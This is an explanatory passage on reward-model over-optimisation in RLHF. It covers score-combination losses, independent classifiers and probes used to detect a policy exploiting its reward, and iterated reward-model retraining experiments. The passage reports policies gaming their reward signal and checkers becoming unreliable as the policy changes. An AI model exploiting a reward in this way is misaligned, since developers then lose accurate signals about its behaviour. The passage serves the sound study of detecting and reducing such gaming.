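Combining scores from pairwise reward models takes care because the scores have no fixed zero. If one model scores every reply to a prompt 5 points higher than another, the minimum will nearly always come from the lower-scoring model. Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by adding a small loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Classifiers trained on labels for single texts don't need this extra loss.

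### A second classifier for checking

A classifier that plays no part in training can show when the policy has started to exploit the reward. To measure how independent it has to be, Eisenstein and colleagues took the responses that one reward model had ranked highest and scored them with other reward models. Models that shared its pretraining overrated these responses, while models with different pretraining gave them significantly lower scores. The gap remained in larger models. If the reward comes from a fine-tuned RoBERTa, another fine-tuned RoBERTa is therefore a poor check.

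The checker can also become less reliable as the policy changes. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) used DPO with a text classifier to cut a model's toxicity rate from 0.23 to 0.11. It also used probes, small classifiers that detect toxicity from the language model's internal vectors. After the DPO training, held-out probes scored a toxic example above a harmless one about 87% of the time. When ten other probes supplied the training signal instead of the text classifier, the held-out probes did so over 99% of the time, but toxicity fell only to about 0.15. A developer who relies on a second classifier still needs some human labels to confirm that it works on the trained policy's outputs.

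### Retraining on the policy's outputs

The most thorough remedy is to collect labels on the policy's current outputs and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using small decoder reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, about the size of BERT. In each of four rounds, the researchers used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to label new pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, trained a new small reward model, and then trained the 410-million-parameter policy for 6,000 steps.

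In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth round it stayed positive beyond that point. Training each new reward model on the labels from all the rounds worked better than using only the newest labels. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Starting each round from the original model was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the latest policy instead, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score at or below zero in the last two rounds. A better reward model couldn't repair it, partly because the policy's outputs had become too uniform for training to find better ones. This is a reason for developers to keep the original model and discard an over-optimised policy.

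Gao and colleagues had used their curve to estimate the benefit of retraining. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, the final gold score rises by b · d · log k. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four, which fits the diminishing gains that Wolf and colleagues found. The estimate assumes that each round continues from the last policy, the approach that failed in the later experiment. This may still hold for short rounds that end before the policy over-optimises, but Wolf and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps with almost no KL penalty.

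Using several reward models can partly replace pooling the labels. With the 160-million-parameter models, taking the lowest score from every round's reward model worked almost as well as pooling by the fourth round. With the 70-million-parameter models, it did noticeably worse. Pooling is the better choice for a small encoder, since retraining it on a few thousand extra labels takes very little compute.
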